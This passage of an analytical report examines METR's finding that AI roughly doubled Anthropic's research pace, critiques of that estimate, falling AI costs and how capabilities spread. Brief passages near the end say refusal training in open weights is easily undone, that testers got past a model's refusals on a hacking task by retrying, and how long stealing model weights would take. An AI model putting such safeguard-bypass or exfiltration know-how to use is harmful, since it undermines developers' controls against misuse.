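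METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If that is right, progress from other sources must have sped up by more than the total did. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better methods. If the overall pace doubled while the compute half kept its old pace, the pace of progress from better methods must have tripled (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). METR considered a marked acceleration surprising for a similar reason. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

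METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about this number. On a simple reading, Anthropic without AI would have been moving at 1.2 times its old pace instead of 2 times its old pace. The estimate applies only to October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Claude sped up research mostly by helping people. Employees told METR that Claude's fully autonomous work contributed less, though METR saw some signs that it would soon matter more. METR also found no evidence of a significant bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Still,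 the finding counts somewhat against the view that a lack of chips for experiments will soon stop the loop.

### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

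His reason is fair, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement, and METR itself thinks the public has to do this far more than is ideal. It helps that METR takes no money from the company and that its staff had not expected much acceleration. Still, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so a reader with the full text might reach a different conclusion.

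The main public evidence is the index, but the result depends on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's alternative methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from other developers, it gets 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 may be misleading.

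The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to a company catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others already know, but it can no longer do this once it takes the lead.

It is also unclear whether the pace changed or Anthropic made a single large jump. In 2026 it introduced Mythos, a new family of models above its Opus line. Anthropic's own analysis put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, within the margin of error. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. Such a jump might not happen again until Anthropic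 introduces another new family.

Mowshowitz grants that a one-time jump at Mythos could explain the data from public models, but he thinks the newer internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. So the best public evidence for a lasting change comes from a few models that outsiders can't test.

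The index's tasks have answers that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. In that case, the index could rise twice as fast while progress on messy tasks barely changed.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is better than the evidence for any particular figure, whether 1.1, which would hardly matter, or 2.8, which would be extraordinary.

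### Why the staff surveys count for little

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the day waiting for an experiment to finish. People may also count work they wouldn't have done without AI, such as making an unnecessary chart.

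METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a survey to support the opposite conclusion. In February 2026, the company cited one as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

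### How the estimate rose during the autumn

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

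METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside its main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's testing and safety report published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and found no sustained doubling. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The September finding is therefore out of date, but the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't show that research sped up by that much in a few weeks, because much of the difference comes from which models were in the data.

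### Why a doubled pace is not self-sustaining acceleration

Anthropic was adding staff and chips the whole time, and faster growth in such inputs can double the pace of progress by itself. Under the rough rule from the calibration above, 1% more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, so a company that triples its effort every year also triples its efficiency every year. If it starts multiplying its effort by nine every year instead, its efficiency also rises ninefold a year. That is two triplings a year instead of one, so the pace has doubled without the loop getting any stronger.

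METR ruled out only one of these inputs, faster growth in training compute. Companies also use compute to test ideas and to run AI agents that help their researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months, mentioned above, shows how quickly the share of research compute spent on AI labour can change. A company can't repeat the effect of such a fast shift for long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

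Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% leaves out this kind of growth. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait for tests. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

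labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With fixed compute, research labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of software progress. If compute grows at the same rate as labour, doubling both is enough, and labour then accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives AI itself a share of 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at less than half, and he says the result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

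Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for self-sustaining acceleration, because only what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips counts toward that. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, attributing the compute to AI as well is a reasonable way to explain what happened in 2026.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at spending. According to Naam's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Naam adds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration in their analysis, which leaves open how much came from AI. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made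 the same objection to METR's findings. Those researchers work for Anthropic's competitors, but Garicano and Imas's argument doesn't depend on them.

*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* mentions another possibility, that Anthropic moved training compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on problems with checkable answers. Such a shift could raise scores on checkable tasks without increasing total compute. METR had data on both stages, so it may have considered this, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

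Self-sustaining acceleration requires each new model to make enough additional research possible (roughly 15% per index point, on the earlier calibration). Testing for it therefore requires knowing how the speed-up grows from one model to the next, and not just its current size. If AI doubled the pace of research and later models kept it at that doubled pace without raising it further, progress would still slow as ideas got harder to find. The staff polls give some evidence of growth, with the reported gain doubling in a few months, but they are the evidence METR trusts least.

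Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October by the research organisation GovAI, estimates how likely self-sustaining acceleration is. In his model, AI has to both become able to do more kinds of research task and get more efficient at the tasks it already does. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Recent trends suggest that capability is probably growing fast enough, while efficiency is growing at about the minimum rate needed. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations.

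The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other parameters combined. Anthropic showed METR its records of algorithmic and inference efficiency. Publishing even a coarse version of those records would narrow the disagreement more than another survey would, though it might also help competitors.

### What the companies say about their own automation

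Anthropic and OpenAI also report their own figures on how much research AI does. Most of these figures measure activity rather than results.

The best-known measurement comes from Anthropic, which says Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026) used the same figure to estimate a more than twofold gain. But he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If Claude writes longer code than people do for the same job, the true gain is smaller.

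Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure who leads the work. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than a count of code. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which might overstate Claude's role. The effect on research could also be small if the work Claude led was routine tuning.

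OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs such help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but it is far from being able to run a research programme.

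OpenAI went further in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November 2026, and rated the model "High" for self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, the company reserved that level for a model that helps every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement and is evidence that the company considers the help substantial, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company's models are improving.

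These measures all show that AI took over much more of the work during 2026, but they can't show how much of that work was limiting the pace of research.

### Agents on real research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI can do without much help. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had experts judge the answers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

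The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got similar results. This fits the view that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what a good result looks like.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach. The models tested are also older than the ones behind METR's estimate. So the study is decent evidence that agents in the first half of 2026 could not replace a research team. It is weaker evidence on whether they could speed one up, since a team could use agents for the engineering and supply the judgement itself.

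Data from the companies' daily work cover far more tasks. OpenAI published how often its AI completed internal research tasks of different lengths, first for January to July 2026 and then in a longer update in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam used these data to calculate that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google DeepMind. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and by broken tools.

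Estimates based on benchmarks suggest tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, while someone who knows the codebase might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks use tasks chosen so that a computer can mark them as right or wrong.

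He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This is good evidence that a benchmark score doesn't describe what AI does at work. But as models improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer tasks, which would hold the internal success rate down. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

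AI could double researchers' pace even if it is reliable only on short tasks. A researcher who delegates dozens of 15-minute jobs a day, checks them and redoes the failures can save a great deal of time without trusting the AI with a week's work. Anthropic's employees described this kind of assistance to METR. But these gains depend on people to choose the jobs and catch the mistakes, so they may level off unless AI becomes reliable on longer tasks.

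### How forecasters changed their dates

METR's findings led many people who follow the field to expect highly capable AI sooner. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast would need substantial revision if METR's central estimate is right, but hardly any if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went much further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This result depends mostly on the assumption that each speed-up leads to the next, which the public data can't yet show.

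Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, instead extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data. He projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by the middle of 2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. But Claude may have taken on the easiest work first when the share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, so the last tenth of the tasks could take longer to automate than the first half.

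*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the best-known point of comparison. It described AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz thinks that METR's twofold speed-up puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that it overestimates the length of real-world tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The group has changed its forecasts since 2025. A forecast of self-sustaining acceleration has to be right about both how fast models improve with people in charge, which Mowshowitz looks at, and how much models can do without them, which Naam looks at.

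## How faster research lowers the cost of AI

A better method usually lets a developer build a more capable model for the same money, or an equally capable one for less. So if better methods explain why Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, the abilities of last year's models should also be getting cheaper more quickly. How much cheaper they get depends on who can use the savings and whether companies pass them on.

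### Where the savings come from

Training gets cheaper when a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the changes made to language models between 2012 and 2023. They removed the changes from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times, so some of the savings overlap. A hundred small discoveries by AI agents could likewise save much less compute together than their separate savings would predict.

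A developer can also make a finished model cheaper to run by distilling it into a smaller one, which needs fewer calculations for each fragment of text. Another approach, called mixture of experts, divides a model's parameters into groups and uses only a few groups at a time, so the model can hold a lot of knowledge without using all of its parameters for every word.

Better software saves money without changing the model's abilities. To write each fragment of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the software handles fifty users' requests together, one reading can serve all fifty. Engineers can also store each parameter with fewer digits, so the chip has less to read. And they can rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that set the order of a chip's calculations. FlashAttention, a well-known example, saves time and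 energy without reducing the number of calculations.

The chips are improving too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

### Why running costs may fall first

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, and a faster kernel is among the easiest results in AI research to check. An agent runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares their outputs and run times, and can repeat this thousands of times overnight.

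A new model architecture is much harder to check, because someone has to train models with it, and results from small models can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. It needed 29 times less at a stricter level, and an estimated hundreds of times less at the scale of 2023 models. A researcher who saw only the smallest test would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse in small tests and better in large ones. AI agents that rely on small tests would discard those methods.

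Distillation falls in between. It is easy to check that a small model matches a large one on a benchmark, but the small model may still fail on tasks the benchmark doesn't cover.

Many of the easily checked gains are also limited. Code that already runs at half a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, and if it accounts for half the cost of running a model, that doubling cuts the total cost by only a quarter. AI-assisted research could therefore make existing models cheaper to run quite quickly, but the savings would shrink as each part of the software neared its limit. A further large fall in cost would have to come from better training methods or better chips.

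### A worked illustration

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. This calculation is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast.

If every 15-fold increase in effective compute raises a model's score by the same amount, then doubling the improvement from a year of 15-fold growth requires effective compute to grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold in a year. If training compute still grows only 5-fold, efficiency must grow 225 ÷ 5 = 45-fold.

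If chip prices stayed the same, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $33 million next year at the old pace and $2.2 million at the doubled pace. The difference is this large because all of the extra progress has to come from efficiency, while compute contributes the same amount as before.

The table applies the same calculation to METR's central estimate for Anthropic and to the lower and higher figures that its staff thought possible.

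| Pace of capability gains | Efficiency growth needed per year | Cost of a $100 million capability after one year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 times | $33 million | 25 months |
| 1.3 times | 7 times | $15 million | 14 months |
| 2 times | 45 times | $2.2 million | 7 months |
| 3 times | 675 times | $150,000 | 4 months |

The result also depends on the starting figures. Epoch AI puts compute growth at 4- to 6-fold a year, so efficiency would have to grow 36- to 54-fold a year to double the pace. If efficiency had already been growing 10-fold a year, it would have to grow 500-fold.

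A rate of 45 times a year is far above the estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but it is within the range of 16 to 60 given by the method in a December 2025 post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures how quickly later developers can reach an existing capability with less compute. This "catch-up" progress is more relevant to the price of last year's abilities, and it can be faster because followers may learn from the leaders' models. When a critic objected that the results showed the method to be unreliable, the post's author replied that they only showed how little confidence to place in any particular number. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year.

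Anthropic has better data but hasn't published it in a usable form. *What mattered · week 47* (2026), from the newsletter Way Into AI, describes a slide from the company's stock-market offering that shows the pretraining efficiency curve bending upward. The axis has no numbers, so the acceleration could be almost any size.

The assumption about scores has reasonable support. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores have risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. They rely on work by Epoch AI, including the December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and others that underlies the capability index. But outsiders know little about how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024, so the relationship may have changed without their noticing.

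A bigger problem is that scores can rise without any gain in efficiency when more is spent on each answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tested this in *The Price of Progress* (2025) using GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, and found that about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending on inference. The effect was much smaller on two other benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in programming. To the extent that a doubled pace at Anthropic came from longer answers, the illustration overstates how far costs would fall.

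### Who benefits from better methods

The illustration also assumes that a developer with a small budget gains as much from a new method as one with a large budget. The evidence from before 2024 is against this.

Earlier research had found that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain using small experiments and published estimates for changes they hadn't tested. They then extrapolated to models trained with about a million times as much compute. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain was about 3,360-fold, much closer to the earlier figure.

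At the smallest scales, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain over the period, while chips following Moore's law would have improved about 32-fold in ten years. Small developers therefore probably gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

Efficiency grew about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at large scale. If the two rates kept the same ratio on a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth of 45 times a year for the leaders would mean about 5.4 times for a small developer. The $100 million capability would then cost the small developer about $18 million after a year, rather than $2.2 million.

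Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a method helps only developers with enough compute to exploit it. A developer with too little compute to make full use of today's methods would then gain nothing from new ones. Even for a well-funded developer, savings at a fixed capability should get harder to find, because each one shrinks the training run towards scales where new methods help less.

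But in these experiments, the gains nearly vanish only at very small scales. The estimated gain reaches 3,360 at the large scale, a run of 1.3 × 10²² calculations. A chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 9,000 hours for this run, which would cost $18,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An organisation with a few million dollars could afford runs far above the range in which the gains nearly vanish. Newer methods may need larger runs to produce gains, but the study stops in 2023 and can't show whether they do.

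Research by AI agents could also weaken the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because compute kept growing and they had no reason to look for others. Small runs are cheap, so agents can use them to test many ideas. If thousands of agents worked on improving small models, efficiency at that scale might rise much faster than it has in the past.

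### How fast prices have fallen

Prices are easier to observe than training costs, but published estimates of how much prices fall in a year range from less than 50% to a factor of 900.

The highest estimates of how fast AI prices fall come from tracking the cheapest model that reaches a set score. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price of inference at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens. In February 2025, less than two years after GPT-4's release, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and did better on most benchmarks, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

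But newer models often write much more text to answer the same question, so Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year among models with the best performance for their price. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a fall by a factor of 13 year over year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found the same rate when they estimated the cost of completing tasks since 2023, allowing for different reasoning settings.

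Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that the price per token for the same capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. He combined more than 21,000 posted prices with a capability score for each model.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price at a set level of performance | 9 to 900 times |
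| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Price of AI, year over year | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7 times |

Most of the disagreement is about which models to count. Zhu wants a price index like those that statistical agencies publish, so his covers the whole market, including models that are poor value. Someone who needs one particular ability can choose the cheapest model that has it, and for catastrophic risk, the price of that model matters more than the market average.

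How fast the cost of AI falls also depends on the level of ability required. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. A new ability usually appears first in an expensive model that nobody has yet tried to make cheap, so the easiest savings remain. A newly dangerous ability could therefore get cheaper faster than AI in general.

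Zhu also gives a reason to distrust the high figures. A cheap model that has memorised a test can score well without having the ability being tested, which makes it look like better value than it is. Six of the nine benchmarks he could check showed signs that newer models had seen the questions during training. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the estimated gain in capability under two of his three ways of handling measurement error.

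Zhu's data don't establish that the cost of completed tasks fell, but this is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure. His counts of how much text each model writes come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. He says he can't test their result with his data.

For someone who wants a fixed level of ability and can choose any model, the most useful estimate seems to be that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Only part of this fall comes from research. To isolate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of the chips. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, prices still fell by a factor of about 3 each year, which they attribute to better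 algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better data.

This gives a second way to estimate the effect of faster research, based on running costs. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress in inference, that progress would cut costs by a factor of 9 a year instead of 3. If hardware and competition contributed as much as before, the total yearly reduction would rise from a factor of 5 to 10 to a factor of 15 to 30. A $1,000 task would then cost between $33 and $67 after a year, instead of $100 to $200. This assumes that inference research doesn't run into the ceilings described above.

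### When a fall would be sudden

Prices can fall in steps even if research advances smoothly, because companies rarely change the price of a model they already sell. In Zhu's index, half of the decline from January 2025 to July 2026 came in two months, February and September 2025. The prices of models already on sale barely moved, but new models arrived in both months, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February and two small versions of GPT-5 in September.

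A company that held back its efficiency gains for a while would cause a larger sudden drop in price. If it improved efficiency for six months before releasing anything and then passed on the full saving, the price would fall on the day of release by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, or 6.7 if it grew 45-fold. Faster research therefore increases the price drop that follows any delay in release, whether the delay is for secrecy or safety testing.

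Competition can make AI prices fall suddenly without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sharp drop in the price of middling scores on GPQA-Diamond that didn't appear among open-weight models, and they suspect a price war. Such a fall can't last long because it ends once sellers have given up their excess profit, whereas better technology could keep lowering costs, as *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* explains. A model that sells for three times what it costs to run can suddenly fall to a third of its price, but it won't get any cheaper until the running cost falls.

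Investors seem to take the threat seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, shares in another AI company fell 40% in two days. That company had at times been worth more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars, though its revenue the year before was $106 million.

The fall in cost that is hardest to predict would come from a new training method. The switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 2023 scale, on a logarithmic scale, so progress has depended heavily on one rare discovery. A more recent example is reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, roughly when developers turned to this method.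 Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit is equivalent to ten times the pretraining compute. But reasoning models cost much more to run, so a breakthrough in training may not make the ability cheap to use.

The sudden price drops so far have been fairly small for the market as a whole. Zhu's index fell by roughly a third in February and September 2025 combined. No tenfold fall within a few months appears in his data, though the price of the cheapest model with a particular ability can drop much further than the average. A sudden tenfold fall would most plausibly happen if a company with large unreleased gains launched a small, cheap model to win customers from a rival.

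### What keeps prices up

Zhu's index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although METR's findings suggest that research at Anthropic was speeding up during those months. The reason isn't clear from his data, but one possibility is a shortage of chips. *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

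When chips are scarce, using less compute doesn't automatically lower prices. Suppose new software lets a company serve twice as many customers with the same chips, but demand triples. The company can still sell everything it produces without cutting its prices. AI agents make such a jump in demand more likely, because an agent can work for hours on a task that used to take one question and one answer. Data centres and power supplies take years to build, so supply can't catch up quickly.

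Companies can also keep a saving as profit. Zhu found that new models enter the market at prices close to those of the models they surpass. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year during the main period he studied, so customers got more capability for their money rather than cheaper tokens. He used list prices, though, so he couldn't see any discounts large customers may have received.

The hardest tasks have become more expensive while older abilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Ord notes that over seven years, AI systems came to have 4,000 times as many parameters and to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Developers also made huge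 efficiency gains, but he thinks the cost of the best performance may well have been growing exponentially.

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, looked for this rise in the cost of AI relative to human labour and didn't find it. It compared what a model and a person would cost on tasks near the limit of the model's ability, where the model succeeds about half the time. The ratio of model cost to human cost stayed well below 1, counting only successful attempts. Including failures would roughly double the cost of each success, which would still leave AI cheaper if the ratio was below one half. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but adds that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

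High running costs would limit how many people use an ability every day, but they are a poor barrier against someone who needs it only once. A business won't pay $3,000 for an answer an employee could give in ten minutes, but a criminal group might pay that for a way into a bank. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* concedes that the tasks current models can do cost so little that the price would hardly matter if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous. Cheaper inference changes the risk most for abilities that require a long, expensive run or many failed attempts.

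## How a capability spreads from its first developer

A low running cost only helps people who can get a model with the ability they want. When one company's model gains a new ability, other people can pay to use the model, or download it if the company publishes the parameters. They can also train their own model on its outputs, copy its methods, steal it, or independently develop something similar. These ways to get the ability differ in speed and price, and the first developer can prevent only some of them.

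### Paying for, downloading or stealing a model

A capability spreads fastest through paid access. The developer runs the model on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet and pay by the token. They need no chips of their own and never receive the model's parameters. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that this keeps the developer in control, because it can charge for use and build in safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model.

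A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up all of these controls. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can easily undo that training. AISI's testers had little need to do so when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, because they could get past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Large models still need expensive machines. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes that Kimi K3 is too big for people to run locally. Most users therefore rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them, but a group with enough chips can run the model itself.

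Someone who steals a model gets its parameters, just as they would from an open-weight release, possibly before the developer has released anything. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The size of the file offers some protection if the company limits outgoing traffic. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.4 terabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy that in under seven hours at 100 megabytes a second. A cap of 1 megabyte a second would stretch the copying to about 28 days and give security staff more time to notice. The thief also wouldn't learn from the parameters how the company trained the model or how to build the next one.

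### Training on a model's outputs

A developer can distill another developer's model through ordinary paid access, by buying answers from it and training on them. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens. Even at that high price, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total, would cost $625,000. The copying developer also needs a capable model to start from and the compute to train it further.

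A developer can't easily stop customers from training a new model on its model's answers, because an answer looks the same whether the customer reads it or trains on it. But the new model learns only from what those answers contain, and if the original model refuses to write attack code, they won't include any.

Kimi K3 may be an example. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found it better than China's GLM-5.2 at attacking computer systems, a new high for open-weight models. They also found it far behind the leading US models, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. By contrast, @IT puts K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a general index. The same pattern could appear without distillation if the leading models had only recently learned to write such attacks.

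Less than a week after Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, and hinted at bans and sanctions. The accusations don't establish how much of K3's ability came from distillation. The legal case against distillation is also weak, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's parameters. Companies therefore complain that distillation breaks their terms of service.

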